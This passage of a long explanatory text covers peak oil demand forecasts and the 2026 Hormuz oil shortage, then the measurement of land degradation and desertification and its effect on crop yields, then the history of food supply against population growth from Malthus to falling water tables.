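Peak oil demand is the point after which world demand for oil falls each year, regardless of how much is left in the ground. Forecasts of it have become more common than forecasts of a peak in supply, but so far they have been no more accurate. In 2009 Deutsche Bank expected demand to peak around 2016. In 2020 BP published three scenarios, and in two of them demand never returned to its pre-pandemic level. Actual demand has since passed that level. BP later thought the peak might come as early as 2025, but it pushed the date back in September 2025, according to the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay.

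The most influential projections come from the IEA. In the 2024 edition of its *World Energy Outlook*, oil demand peaked before 2030 in all three scenarios. The agency repeated that view in June 2025. It expected demand to grow by about 0.7 million barrels a day in both 2025 and 2026 and very little after that, then dip slightly in 2030, according to Axios' *Key agency sticks to its guns on peak oil demand* (2025).

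Five months later the IEA restored its "current policies" scenario, which it had dropped after 2019. The scenario assumes that governments add nothing to existing laws and rules. Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) reports that oil demand in this scenario rises from 100 mb/d in 2024 to 105 mb/d in 2035 and 113 mb/d in 2050. OPEC expected demand to reach 123 mb/d by mid-century.

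Critics saw the restored scenario as an admission of error. NCEA (2026), an American energy think tank, argued that the earlier projections of a near-term peak had assumed governments would meet their goals for moving away from fossil fuels. Evans attributes the scenario's return to pressure from the Trump administration, but the IEA's director, Fatih Birol, denied this. The IEA's report also kept its "stated policies" scenario, which includes well-developed plans that are not yet law. In that scenario, oil demand still peaked around 2030 (Fortune, 2025). AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf Arab states, therefore disputes that the IEA reversed itself.

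AGSI is right about the wording, and the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* states that none of its scenarios is a forecast. But the agency's advice to investors changed. In 2024 it suggested that the risk of investing too little in oil had receded. A year later, according to S&P Global, it estimated that the world would need 25 million barrels a day from new projects within a decade to keep the market in balance.

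The 2026 edition appeared in November, during the Hormuz crisis, and its main scenarios changed little. Under stated policies, demand is just over 101 mb/d in 2035. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035* describes a new case in which governments respond to the crisis by speeding up electrification and efficiency. In that case, demand falls to 97 mb/d in 2035 and 85 mb/d in 2050, and electric vehicles displace more than 11 mb/d by 2035. Beer (2026), in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, stresses that fossil fuel use falls only incrementally in four of the agency's five scenarios.

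The stated-policies figure for 2035 is close to the 100 mb/d that Argus gives for 2024, so demand in that scenario would be nearly flat around its peak. A slightly faster or slower switch to electric cars can then move the date of the peak by years while barely changing the amount of oil burned. How quickly demand falls after the peak matters more to anyone planning a refinery than the date of the peak.

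War can upset even a forecast for the current year. In June 2026 the IEA expected oil demand to fall by 1.1 mb/d that year, after lowering its estimate by 0.7 mb/d, according to World Oil's *IEA cuts 2026 oil demand outlook as Hormuz reopening nears* (2026). By August it expected a fall of 1.6 mb/d, and Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA revises down 2026 oil demand forecast* (2026) reported that the agency expected growth to return in the fourth quarter. In November it expected a fall of 2.7 mb/d for the year, and Xinhua reported that it now expected fourth-quarter demand to be 2.7 mb/d lower than a year earlier.

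### The Hormuz shortage of 2026

About a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz, and the IEA had warned in its 2024 Outlook that conflict could interrupt these shipments. After war closed the strait in late February, Gulf producers had to shut wells because they couldn't ship the oil. In May, the worst month for which the August report had data, world demand was 5.8 mb/d lower than a year earlier.

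Oil supply then rose and fell with the fighting. Brent fell to $73.81 a barrel in June as ships returned to the Strait of Hormuz, according to Al-Monitor's *Oil falls below $74 as Hormuz traffic recovers after Iran war* (2026). Renewed attacks had pushed it back above $85 by July, and Gulf producers still had 8.3 million barrels a day of output shut down that month. In August, Gnana's *Strait of Hormuz traffic drops to seven ships* (2026) reported that hopes of a US-Iran deal were fading.

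By October Gulf crude exports had almost recovered, but they slipped again in November as Iran stepped up its attacks. The Associated Press's *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast* (2026) gives an average of about 13 mb/d for that month, some 80% of the pre-war level. About two-thirds of it passed through the strait in a shipping lane under American protection. Crews sailed at night with their location systems and mobile phones switched off, and transferred the oil to tankers waiting outside. The rest went through pipelines that bypass the strait. By then the war had killed 26 seafarers.

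Five tankers struck mines on 30 November and 1 December. Brent stood at $96.30 on 2 December, according to Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026). Oil cost more than it had in July, when far less was leaving the Gulf. Analysts at the bank ING attributed part of the price to the risk of further attacks, and they still expected a growing surplus in 2027. Cui reports that in November the IEA also forecast a surplus for 2027, with supply of 108.1 mb/d, nearly 4 mb/d more than demand.

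Fuel users may not benefit from that surplus immediately. Refineries around the Gulf also lost exports, attacks damaged Russian refineries, and diesel remained scarce after crude had become easier to buy.

The IEA puts the total loss of Gulf supply at 2.8 billion barrels, about four weeks of world consumption. Countries and companies drew down their stocks by 462 million barrels, which covered about a sixth of the loss. Other producers and lower consumption had to make up the rest. Most of the lost oil is still underground, so the largest supply disruption on record has slightly slowed depletion. But it also showed how painful a sudden loss can be when cars and lorries have few immediate alternatives to oil, which was Hirsch's main worry.

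### How to recognise real depletion

The record gives good reason to distrust anyone who names a year for the end of oil growth, whether from lack of supply or lack of demand. Past forecasters mostly underestimated how much oil there was, but their errors don't show that the stock is endless. Even Deming, who calls Hubbert's theory falsified, describes the fixed natural endowment of oil as "indisputable".

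Americans use about 22 barrels of oil each per year, nearly five times the world average. If 10.3 billion people did the same, the world would need about 600 million barrels a day, and today's reserves of 1.7 trillion barrels would last less than eight years. Lynch has put the total resource at around 10 trillion barrels, which would last only about 45 years at that rate, even if companies could recover all of it. Oil has proved more plentiful than pessimists predicted, but it could not supply everyone at the American rate for long, so a lasting economy of abundance would need other sources of energy.

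If depletion had begun, output would keep falling for years at high prices, even with exporters pumping all they could and no blockade to explain the loss. A fall in output alone would not be enough evidence. Output also falls when customers want less oil, but then the price tends to fall too, and companies leave usable wells idle. In a war or an embargo the price rises, but the missing oil is still available, and output recovers when ships can sail again.

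Other evidence should appear before that point. In many countries at once, companies would drill more wells each year and get less oil from each. New reserves would fall short of production even after a long period of high prices, and the energy needed to produce each barrel would rise steeply. A year with few discoveries is much weaker evidence, because companies explore less when oil is cheap.

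American shale may provide the next clear test of an oil forecast. In 2025 the US Energy Information Administration projected that shale output would peak at about 10 million barrels a day in 2027. If output falls while prices are high and companies are drilling as fast as they can, the best rock is probably running out. A decline because cheap oil has made drilling unprofitable would be little evidence of how much oil remains.

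## How much land is degraded or turning to desert, and what that does to harvests

Land degradation is a lasting loss of the land's capacity to grow plants or provide other services, such as storing water. Farmers can often restore degraded land, so the danger for an economy of abundance is that people damage land faster than it recovers. Researchers have argued for half a century about whether this is happening, partly because they measure different things.

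### How land loses its fertility

Water erosion begins when raindrops hit bare ground and break up clumps of soil. The fine particles clog the surface, so water runs off instead of soaking in, carrying fertile topsoil with it. Wind also strips topsoil from dry, bare fields, as it did on the American Great Plains in the 1930s. Ploughs move soil downhill too, because they throw it farther down a slope than up.

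Irrigation can leave enough salt in a field to harm crops. If a farmer applies a metre of water a year and each litre contains half a gram of salt, 5 tonnes of salt stay behind on every hectare after the water evaporates or plants take it up. Extra water can wash the salt below the roots, but only if the land drains well. Otherwise the water table rises and brings the salt back up. FAO's *The State of the World's Land and Water Resources* (2025) conservatively estimates that salt has degraded 24 million hectares of irrigated cropland and 82 million hectares of rainfed cropland.

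Soil also loses organic matter, the decaying remains of plants and animals, which binds soil together and holds water. Ploughing lets in air, which helps microbes consume the organic matter. About half of organic matter is carbon, and soils often lose a quarter or more of their carbon within a few decades of first cultivation. Each harvest also removes nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. Farmers who can't afford to replace these nutrients slowly exhaust the soil. Where fertiliser is cheap, farmers often apply too much, which makes the soil acidic and pollutes rivers.

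Heavy tractors and large herds squeeze the air out of soil. Water then soaks in slowly, so a compacted field can flood in a storm and be short of water soon afterwards. Overgrazing is the main cause of damage to pasture. If animals eat grass faster than it regrows, they expose the ground to erosion, and shrubs that livestock won't eat may replace the grass.

### Soil loss, soil formation and the 60 harvests

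New soil forms as rock weathers and plants add organic matter, often at less than a tenth of a millimetre a year. A millimetre of soil across one hectare weighs about 13 tonnes. Water removed about that much soil from the average hectare of cropland in 2012, according to one modelled estimate in Rural Voice's *FAO Report Warns Global Soil Management Remains Unsustainable*. Experts often treat a loss of 6 tonnes per hectare a year as acceptable, but even that is several times the rate at which most soils form. In field studies, ploughing moved about 30 tonnes per hectare a year, although much of that soil stays in the field and piles up at the bottom of the slope.

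In 2014 a senior FAO official said that all the world's topsoil could be gone within 60 years, and campaigners turned this into a warning that only 60 harvests remained. In 2017 Michael Gove, then the UK's environment secretary, said the country was 30 to 40 years away from "the fundamental eradication of soil fertility". Hannah Ritchie looked for the source of such numbers in *Do we only have 60 harvests left?* (Our World in Data, 2021) and found no scientific basis for any of them. To lose its top 30 centimetres of soil in 60 years, the average field would have to lose about 65 tonnes per hectare every year, five times the modelled rate.

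The best measurements come from Evans, Quinton and colleagues (2020), in *Soil lifespans and how they can be extended*. They collected erosion rates from 255 sites in 38 countries, subtracted the rate at which soil forms from the rate of erosion, and calculated how long the top 30 centimetres would last. More than 90% of the conventionally farmed soils were getting thinner, and 16% would lose that layer within a century. The median for the thinning soils was 491 years, according to FarmingUK's *'Only 60 harvests left' claim is overblown, scientist says*. Some soils were getting thicker, particularly where farmers used conservation methods.

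These figures may not represent the world's farmland, because researchers tend to measure erosion where it is a problem. Measurements on small plots also count soil as lost when it has only moved a few metres downhill. But yields can fall long before the topsoil is gone. The measurements don't support a worldwide deadline, but losing a field's topsoil within a century would be a serious problem for the farmers who depend on it.

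### The advancing Sahara

The idea that deserts were spreading across the world's farmland grew out of a disaster in the Sahel, the belt of dry grassland south of the Sahara. The rains failed repeatedly from 1968 to 1973, and herds and perhaps 100,000 people died. Many scientists blamed herders and farmers for stripping the land of plants.

In 1975 the ecologist Hugh Lamprey surveyed northern Sudan by aircraft and car. He compared the desert's edge with a 1958 vegetation map and concluded that it had moved south by 90 to 100 kilometres in 17 years, or 5 to 6 kilometres a year. But the edge on the 1958 map was based largely on rainfall records, and Lamprey did his survey soon after a severe drought, so the comparison can't establish a steady advance.

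Officials and journalists repeated Lamprey's rate for years anyway, as if it described the whole southern Sahara. At a 1977 UN conference in Nairobi, governments adopted a plan to halt desertification by 2000.

Swedish geographers led by Ulf Helldén checked the claim in the same part of Sudan in the 1980s, using satellite images and fieldwork. They found that the desert's edge was not moving steadily and that harvests fell in dry years and recovered in wet ones. Compton Tucker of NASA and two colleagues then mapped the whole Sahara by satellite for each year from 1980 to 1990. The desert grew from 8.6 million square kilometres in 1980 to almost 10 million in the drought of 1984. The next year the rains improved, and the desert's southern edge retreated by 110 kilometres.

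Later research also weakened the case against the herders. In 2003 Alessandra Giannini and colleagues reproduced much of the long drought in a climate model driven only by observed ocean temperatures. People did damage land in the Sahel, especially around wells and villages, but the popular image of sand dunes advancing across farmland was wrong. The 1994 UN Convention to Combat Desertification (UNCCD) defines desertification as land degradation in dry regions, whether climate or people cause it.

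### Why drylands became greener

Since the early 1980s, satellites have recorded an increase in green leaf cover across much of the world's drylands, including the Sahel. Much of the Sahel's recovery is due to higher rainfall, because the satellite record began during one of the driest periods of the 20th century.

Carbon dioxide has also helped. Plants take it in and lose water through the same pores in their leaves. When the air contains more carbon dioxide, they can open the pores less and grow more leaves with the same rain. Randall Donohue and colleagues calculated in 2013 that the 14% rise in carbon dioxide between 1982 and 2010 should have increased leaf cover in warm, dry regions by 5 to 10%. After removing the effect of rainfall, they found an actual increase of 11%.

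A 2019 study by Chi Chen and colleagues attributed 82% of India's greening since 2000 to cropland, where irrigation and fertiliser let farmers grow more crops a year. In China, new forests contributed more than farmland did.

Greening is good evidence against a general spread of deserts, but weaker evidence that soils are healthy. A satellite can record a pasture as greener when thorn bushes have replaced its grass, and an irrigated field can stay green until the well runs dry.

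### Why estimates of degraded land differ so much

In 2015 Holly Gibbs and Meghan Salmon compared the main global estimates of degraded land. The totals ranged from less than 1 billion hectares to more than 6 billion, or from less than a tenth of the world's ice-free land to almost half. The maps disagreed just as widely about where the damage was, according to *The extent and cost of land degradation* (2017).

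The oldest world map of soil degradation, GLASOD, is based on the judgement of more than 250 soil scientists. Around 1990 they assessed how badly people had damaged the soil in their own regions, and classed 1,964 million hectares as degraded. Local experts can recognise old damage that instruments miss, but two experts may judge the same land differently.

Satellites are more consistent, but they record changes in plant growth, not the state of the soil. *How is Gaia doing?* (2025), from ISRIC, the Dutch-based soil institute that organised GLASOD, reports that plant growth fell on 28.5% of the world's land between 1981 and 2021 and rose on 26%. The areas where it fell include northern forests that burned, and we can learn little about farming from those losses.

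Modellers can instead compare land today with an estimate of what it would be like if people had never used it. FAO's *Tackling land degradation for sustainable agrifood systems* (2025) reports that, by this standard, people have increased soil erosion fourfold and removed 30% of the world's tree cover. The method captures thousands of years of change. However, land in its natural state isn't necessarily productive, and a marsh may make an excellent wheat field once drained.

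Governments reported to the UNCCD that 15.5% of their land was degraded in 2019. They normally count an area as degraded if any one of land cover, plant growth or soil carbon gets worse. They use 2000–2015 as the baseline, so soil that washed away in earlier centuries doesn't count.

Each method would give a different assessment of a field that lost much of its topsoil to rain before 1950 but now produces rising yields with plenty of fertiliser.

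| Method | Global result | Likely verdict on the field |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | 1,964 million hectares degraded | Degraded |
| Satellite trend | 28.5% of land degrading, 26% improving | Improving |
| Comparison with a natural state | Erosion up fourfold, tree cover down 30% | Degraded |
| Country reports | 15.5% of reported land degraded | Stable or improving |

Current UN figures differ too. FAO's land and water report puts human-induced degradation at 1,660 million hectares, including 480 million of cropland and 560 million of pasture. The degraded cropland and pasture make up about 22% of all agricultural land, whereas the UNCCD has put the share at 52%. FAO's figures imply that people have degraded nearly a third of cropland, but they don't measure how severely.

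FAO launched the newest assessment, *Status of the World's Soil Resources 2026*, in August at the UNCCD's conference in Ulaanbaatar. It rated soil management as poor or very poor in 52.5% of regional assessments. *World's soils deteriorating while solutions go unused* (2026), a news report on the launch, presented this as more than half of the world's soils being in poor condition. But a region can manage its soil badly while the soil is still fertile, and the 52.5% is a share of regional assessments, not of land area.

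The FAO report found that management had deteriorated since 2015 in 58% of assessments and improved in about 10%, according to DevelopmentAid's *FAO report warns soil degradation is worsening as adoption of solutions lags* (2026). Erosion was the worst threat. More than 300 experts contributed, so the report draws on far more knowledge than GLASOD did, but it still depends heavily on their judgment.

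### What degradation does to harvests

For food supply, the number of degraded hectares matters less than the size of the lost harvest. FAO's *The State of Food and Agriculture 2025* (2025) made an ambitious attempt to estimate that loss. It begins with a "debt", the difference between the land's present condition and its natural one, for three properties of the soil:

- For carbon, the modellers estimated how much the soil held before agriculture, around 10,000 BC.
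- For erosion, they trained a machine-learning model on protected areas, used it to predict the natural plant cover elsewhere, and calculated how much soil would wash away under that cover.
- For water, they used long-term changes in soil moisture, as satellites measure it.

The modellers then compared these debts with the yield gap, the difference between what a field produces and what it could produce. A simple comparison is misleading because intensive farming both raises harvests and wears out the soil, so the most degraded cropland often has the highest yields. They therefore compared squares of land about 10 kilometres across while adjusting for climate, fertiliser, irrigation, machinery, income and many other influences.

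In *Land degradation is associated with larger crop yield gaps across global croplands*, Hadi, Ray and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach on 405,084 squares, with data from around 2010, and added soil compaction and tree loss. On average, 10% more degradation was associated with a 1.75% larger yield gap. Where farmers get 80% of the attainable harvest, the gap would widen from 20% to 20.35%, and the harvest would shrink by about 0.4%.

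One paper estimates that a 10% increase in degradation worldwide corresponds to a loss of 20 million tonnes of crops a year, enough to feed 71 million people. The lost crops would be worth about 0.2% of what farmers earn from all crops. The 20 million tonnes is the effect of a 10% change, not the total loss from all past degradation, though the paper's summary could easily be misread that way.

FAO has a larger estimate: reversing 10% of the debt would restore 44 million tonnes a year and feed 154 million people. The two calculations use harvests from different years and different measures of degradation. Multiplying FAO's figure by ten gives 440 million tonnes a year for repairing all the damage, or 4% to 5% of the world's crops by weight. This is only a rough indication, since the relationship may not hold for such a large change.

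FAO's best-known result is that 1.7 billion people live where land degradation has made crop yields at least 10% lower. That figure includes people in towns and people who buy food from elsewhere, so it doesn't measure how many go hungry because of bad soil. The press release for the report, FAO's *1.7 billion people experience lower crop yields due to land degradation* (2025), says that yields in these areas "are falling", but the method can't show this because it compares different places at one time. Yields can rise every year and still be lower than they would have been on healthy soil.

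FAO says that degradation causes lower yields, whereas Hadi and colleagues are right to call the link only an association. If farmers settled the best land first, the land with the longest history of damage was naturally the richest, and the comparison could understate the harm. The estimates also leave out salt damage, nutrient depletion and abandoned fields. The true loss could therefore be considerably larger, though the results don't suggest that world harvests are about to collapse.

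The omission of nutrients matters most in Africa. Hadi and colleagues found fairly small losses from degradation there and concluded that fertiliser, irrigation and access to markets would do more to raise yields. Yet Big3Africa's *Sub-Saharan Africa’s Soils Among World’s Worst, FAO Warns of Food Security Threat* reports that the 2026 assessment rated the region very poor for erosion, carbon loss and nutrient management. The two findings are compatible because a lack of fertiliser both keeps yields low and drains the soil of nutrients, and the yield models don't measure that nutrient loss. Badly degraded soils also respond weakly to fertiliser, so farmers may need to rebuild organic matter before they get the full benefit.

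In rich countries, farmers can afford enough fertiliser to hide much of the damage, so degradation raises their costs instead of reducing their harvests. If costs rise too high, they give up the land. FAO estimates that farmers abandon nearly 4 million hectares of cropland a year, possibly because of degradation, although farmers also leave good land when they find better work in cities.

### What restoration has achieved

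One of the most successful restoration efforts began in southern Niger in the 1980s. Farmers had been clearing the shoots that grew from old tree stumps in their fields. Encouraged by aid workers such as the Australian Tony Rinaudo, they began to prune and protect the strongest shoots. The trees sheltered crops from the wind and supplied firewood and fodder. Farmers also gained more say over trees that the state had treated as its own, so they had a reason to look after them.

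By the mid-2000s the practice had spread across about 5 million hectares. Chris Reij and colleagues estimated in 2009 that it had added about 500,000 tonnes to Niger's annual grain harvest. Better rains probably explain some of the improvement, but neighbouring areas with similar rain and different farming had fewer trees. The practice mainly required the farmers' own labour.

The Great Green Wall is far behind its target of restoring 100 million hectares by 2030. The African Union launched the project in 2007 as a belt of trees from Senegal to Djibouti and later broadened it to include other kinds of restoration. A 2020 review for the UNCCD counted only 4 million hectares restored in the planned zone, or about 18 million including related projects elsewhere in the participating countries. Many seedlings died because nobody watered them or kept animals away. The review calculated that governments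 would have to restore 8.2 million hectares a year to meet the target, at an annual cost of $4.3 billion, or about $520 a hectare.

That is a small sum beside most estimates of the damage, which vary enormously. FAO cites a worldwide cost of about $300 billion a year. CABI (2015), an agricultural research organisation, reported an estimate of $6.3 trillion to $10.6 trillion for lost "ecosystem services", which include benefits that nobody buys or sells. That estimate depends heavily on the prices economists assign to such benefits, so it is a poor guide to how much money restoration would save.

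Even on the lower estimate, the public bears most of the loss, rather than the people who use the land. Rural Voice reports that farmers are more likely to adopt conservation methods that soon raise yields or cut costs. Farmers in Niger got firewood and fodder within a few years, while villagers along the Great Green Wall often had little to gain from guarding someone else's seedlings.

Money for restoration remains scarce. At the Ulaanbaatar conference, the UNCCD and Luxembourg launched a fund that aims to raise up to $400 million for drought resilience, less than a tenth of what the Great Green Wall alone would need each year (UNCCD, 2026). Cheap robots could reduce the cost of building terraces and tending seedlings, but restoration in very dry places would still depend on rain.

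### How to tell whether repair is keeping up

Existing data can't show whether the world is damaging land faster than it restores it. To find out, researchers would need to return to the same randomly chosen fields and pastures every few years and measure the soil's depth, carbon, nutrients, salt and compaction. The European Union has sampled topsoil in this way since 2009, but many poorer countries have no comparable survey. Researchers would also have to keep abandoned fields in the sample, because otherwise the average would improve whenever a farmer gave up on the worst land.

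Researchers would also need to separate the soil's own fertility from the effect of fertiliser. They could ask farmers to leave a narrow strip of each sampled field unfertilised and compare its yield from year to year, after allowing for the weather and better seeds. The Rothamsted research station in England has grown wheat on such a plot since 1843 and still harvests about a tonne per hectare. If yields on thousands of these strips fell over 20 years while yields beside them held steady, the soil would be losing fertility and fertiliser would be making up for the loss. If yields on the strips rose on more land than they fell, more land would be recovering than degrading.

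## Whether food supply has kept ahead of population

World harvests have risen faster than population for more than sixty years, though soil can lose fertility even while harvests rise. Forecasters have repeatedly predicted mass hunger since the 18th century, each time with a different reason to think food could not keep up.

### Malthus and the two ratios

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus argued against the philosopher William Godwin, who thought a more equal society could end poverty. Malthus held that a population with plenty of food doubles every 25 years, as the American population had. He thought food output could at best grow by a fixed amount in each 25-year period. If Britain started with seven million people and just enough food for them, after a century it would have 112 million people and food for 35 million.

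Malthus did not expect Britain to reach 112 million people. As food ran short, wages would fall, poor people would put off marriage and more of their children would die. Cheap labour would then encourage farmers to clear more land, food would become easier to afford, and families would grow until the gain was gone. He called this "decisive against the possible existence of a society" in which everyone lived in ease and leisure. In this early argument against an economy of abundance, better machines would not end the cycle, because people would respond to any extra food by having more children.

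Malthus also calculated that over 225 years an unchecked world population would grow 512-fold and food tenfold. The world had roughly a billion people when he wrote and 8.1 billion when the 225 years ended in 2023, so a tenfold increase in food would have been enough. He was most wrong about family size. As people became richer and fewer children died, parents in one country after another chose to have fewer children, although they could have fed more.

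Malthus described the past much better than the future. After the Black Death killed at least a third of England's people, labourers' wages bought more food for over a century, but labourers lost most of that gain when the population recovered.

### Crookes and nitrogen from the air

By 1901 Great Britain had 37 million people and imported most of its wheat. The chemist William Crookes thought those imports would fail. In an 1898 address, which he later expanded into the book *The Wheat Problem*, he counted just over 500 million wheat eaters worldwide, up from about 370 million in 1870. He believed that little suitable land was left and expected a serious wheat shortage by 1931. The Spectator compared his warning to Jevons's prediction about coal.

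Crookes also proposed a remedy, urging chemists to find a way to turn nitrogen from the air into fertiliser. Crops need nitrogen to make protein, but they can't use the nitrogen in the air because its atoms are bound tightly in pairs. Farmers at the time relied on manure, on crops such as clover whose roots host nitrogen-fixing bacteria, and on nitrate from Chilean mines. The German chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated a way to fix nitrogen from the air in 1909, and Carl Bosch had turned it into an industrial process by 1913. Factories combine nitrogen with hydrogen over an iron catalyst at about 450°C and 200 times atmospheric pressure to make ammonia, the starting point for nearly all nitrogen fertiliser.

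In 1931 the world had so much wheat that its price had collapsed. Synthetic nitrogen contributed little to this surplus, because few farmers outside Europe used much of it. Crookes had underestimated how much land farmers could still plough. Canadian farmers, for example, sowed about six times as much wheat in 1930 as in 1900. But he was right that synthetic nitrogen would matter once the easy land was gone. Nearly half of the world's people now depend on food grown with it.

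### The famines forecast for the 1970s

In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, predicted that poor countries would soon need far more grain than the United States could give away. They proposed sorting countries as army doctors sort the wounded, and put India among those that food aid could not save. A year later Paul Ehrlich, who later lost the metals bet with Simon, opened *The Population Bomb* with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He expected hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s.

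Plant breeders were already developing wheat and rice that could produce more grain. If a farmer gives traditional wheat a lot of nitrogen, the ears grow heavy and the tall stalks fall over. Working in Mexico, the American agronomist Norman Borlaug bred short, stiff-stemmed wheat that could carry much heavier ears. Breeders in the Philippines did the same for rice. India imported 18,000 tonnes of the new wheat seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. This spread of new seeds, fertiliser and irrigation became known as the Green Revolution.

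Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s, mainly in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia. This was a small fraction of the deaths Ehrlich had predicted. If the American government had followed the Paddocks' advice and cut off food aid to India, it could have done great harm.

The pessimists had reasons for alarm. India had suffered two severe droughts in a row and was living partly on American grain, and the world's population was growing by about 2% a year, close to the fastest rate ever. Borlaug himself said in 1970 that the gains from the new crops would be temporary unless population growth slowed. The growth rate has since fallen by more than half.

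### Sixty years of harvests

The table compares the early 1960s with 2023. It draws on Our World in Data's *Global cereal production has grown much faster than population* and *Cereal yields have increased in all regions, but Africa lags behind*, and on the FAO's land and water report and *Food balance sheets 2010–2023*.

| Measure | 1961 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 3.1 billion | 8.1 billion | 2.6-fold |
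| Cereal harvest | 0.9 billion tonnes | 3.1 billion tonnes | 3.5-fold |
| Cereal yield per hectare | 1.4 tonnes | 4.2 tonnes (2024) | Tripled |
| Calories available per person per day | about 2,200 | 3,016 | Up by over a third |
| Cropland | about 1,360 million hectares (1964) | 1,570 million hectares | Up 16% |
| Cropland per person | about 0.42 hectares (1964) | 0.19 hectares | More than halved |
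| All farmland, including pasture | about 4,440 million hectares (1964) | 4,800 million hectares | Up 8% |

A harvest is the harvested area multiplied by the yield, so it is possible to work out how much each contributed. Between 1964 and 2023, FAO reports, cereal yields rose by 184% and the harvested area by 10%. The harvest therefore grew by a factor of 2.84 × 1.10, or about 3.1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

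ln(2.84) + ln(1.10) = 1.044 + 0.095 = 1.139

Yield accounts for 1.044 of the 1.139, or 92% of the growth, and area for 8%. FAO gives 95% and 5% because it compares the two percentage increases directly, which slightly understates area's contribution.

The split between higher yields and extra land differs greatly between continents. In Europe, yields more than tripled while the harvested area shrank by over 40%. In Africa, yields only doubled and the harvested area grew by 112%, so by the same method slightly more than half of the growth came from extra land.

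A field that grows two crops in a year counts twice in the harvested area. After adjusting for this, FAO estimates that land under cereals fell from about 890 million hectares to 780 million. The estimate assumes that farmers double-crop cereals as often as other crops. Oil crops, however, have taken up much more land than before. Between 2010 and 2024 the oil palm harvest rose by 77% and the soya harvest by 50%, and FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025) attributes both increases mainly to larger areas.

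Total farmland has passed a peak, at least for now. FAO's *Land at the crossroads of global challenges* reports that cropland grew by 78 million hectares between 2001 and 2023 while pasture shrank by 151 million, a net fall in farmland of about 75 million hectares. Even so, forests shrank by 109 million hectares over the same period. Sub-Saharan Africa gained 69 million hectares of cropland and lost 72 million hectares of forest.

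### Why people go hungry when there is enough food

Adults and children need an average of a little under 2,400 calories a day, so a supply of 3,016 per person would be more than enough if everyone got an equal share. That supply excludes the 35% of cereals that farmers feed to animals but includes food that households later throw away. Yet UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* (2026) reports that about 645 million people, or 7.8% of the world's population, went hungry in 2025. If each of them were 300 calories a day short, the missing food would amount to less than 1% of the world's supply.

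The Indian economist Amartya Sen explained in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) how people can starve even when food is available. He used the term "entitlements" for the legal means by which a person can get food: growing it, buying it, earning it or claiming it from others. A labourer whose pay stays the same while the price of rice triples can starve even though the shops have plenty of rice.

Sen's main example was Bengal, where famine killed two to three million people in 1943. By his figures, the rice supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had driven up the price of rice, and farm workers' wages had not kept pace. Critics replied that Bengal's crop statistics were very unreliable and that a fungus had ruined much of the harvest. This criticism weakens the example more than the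 theory, because who starves depends on people's entitlements even in a real shortage.

By the same logic, people in a fully automated economy would go hungry even if food were plentiful, unless they owned something or had a right to support.

The 2025 figure was down from 8.6% in 2022, after three yearly falls in a row. FAO has to estimate it from national food supplies and the inequality of people's diets, and gave a range of 608 to 696 million people at a UN briefing. Africa now has more hungry people than Asia for the first time, Raja (2026) reported in *UN: Global hunger stays stubbornly high*. The hunger figure also leaves out many people who eat badly. Nearly one in three people can't afford a healthy diet, according to UNICEF's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026).

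Supply still matters in Africa, where the food available has stayed at around 2,550 calories per person a day since 2010 and cereal yields average 1.7 tonnes per hectare. Because many of the continent's poor are farmers, a better harvest would both increase the food supply and make it easier for them to get food.

### Whether yields can keep rising

World cereal yields have risen by about 45 kilograms per hectare a year since 1961. That was an increase of more than 3% a year at first but is only about 1.1% now, because the same 45 kilograms is added to a much larger yield. This is roughly how Malthus expected food to grow, by a fixed amount. Food has stayed ahead of population because population growth has also slowed, to about 0.8% a year.

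In some places yields have stopped rising. Deepak Ray and colleagues examined records for maize, rice, wheat and soya from about 13,500 districts and other areas between 1961 and 2008. They reported in 2012 that yields had stagnated, collapsed or never improved on 24% to 39% of the land growing these crops. In 2013 they calculated that world yields were rising between 0.9% a year for wheat and 1.6% for maize, well short of the 2.4% needed to double output by 2050.

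But doubling is a demanding target, and FAO now expects the world to need only about 50% more farm output in 2050 than in 2012, or growth of 1.1% a year. In Ray's data, maize and soya yields were growing faster than that, and rice and wheat yields slightly more slowly.

Yields can also plateau for several reasons. Wheat yields in northern Europe are close to the maximum that current varieties and the climate allow, and some growers have cut back on fertiliser because of low prices or pollution rules. In much of Africa, yields are flat but far below what the land could produce. The European plateaus are better evidence of a physical limit, though a new variety could raise that limit.

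Farm productivity growth has slowed. Economists measure it as the growth in output that doesn't come from using more land, labour, machinery or fertiliser. The US Department of Agriculture estimates that it fell from nearly 2% a year in the 2000s to just over 1% in the 2010s. If the slowdown continues, farmers will have to use more land or fertiliser to increase harvests at the same rate.

### Falling water tables

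Irrigated fields make up 22.5% of cropland but produce 48% of crops by value. FAO estimates that more than 60% of irrigated cropland is in areas of high or very high water stress. Rivers refill every year, but many aquifers, the layers of rock and sand that hold groundwater, refill so slowly that pumping them effectively uses up a fixed stock.

Scott Jasechko and colleagues collected measurements from 170,000 wells in more than 40 countries. In 2024 they reported that the decline in groundwater had sped up over the past four decades in 30% of the aquifers they could compare. They also found that some aquifers had recovered after governments restricted pumping or brought in water from elsewhere.

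Yoshihide Wada and colleagues estimated that about a fifth of the world's irrigation water in 2000 came from groundwater that was not being replenished. Assuming this water supports a fifth of irrigated production, losing it would cut the value of the world's crops by about 7% if the land then produced as much as average rainfed land, and by nearly 10% if it produced nothing. The world could absorb that loss over several decades, but it would fall heavily on a few regions. Meha Jain and colleagues calculated in 2021 that if Indian farmers lost access to the groundwater they are depleting, winter cropping could fall by 20% nationwide and by 68% in the worst-affected areas. New canals would make up for only part of that loss.

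### What warming does to harvests

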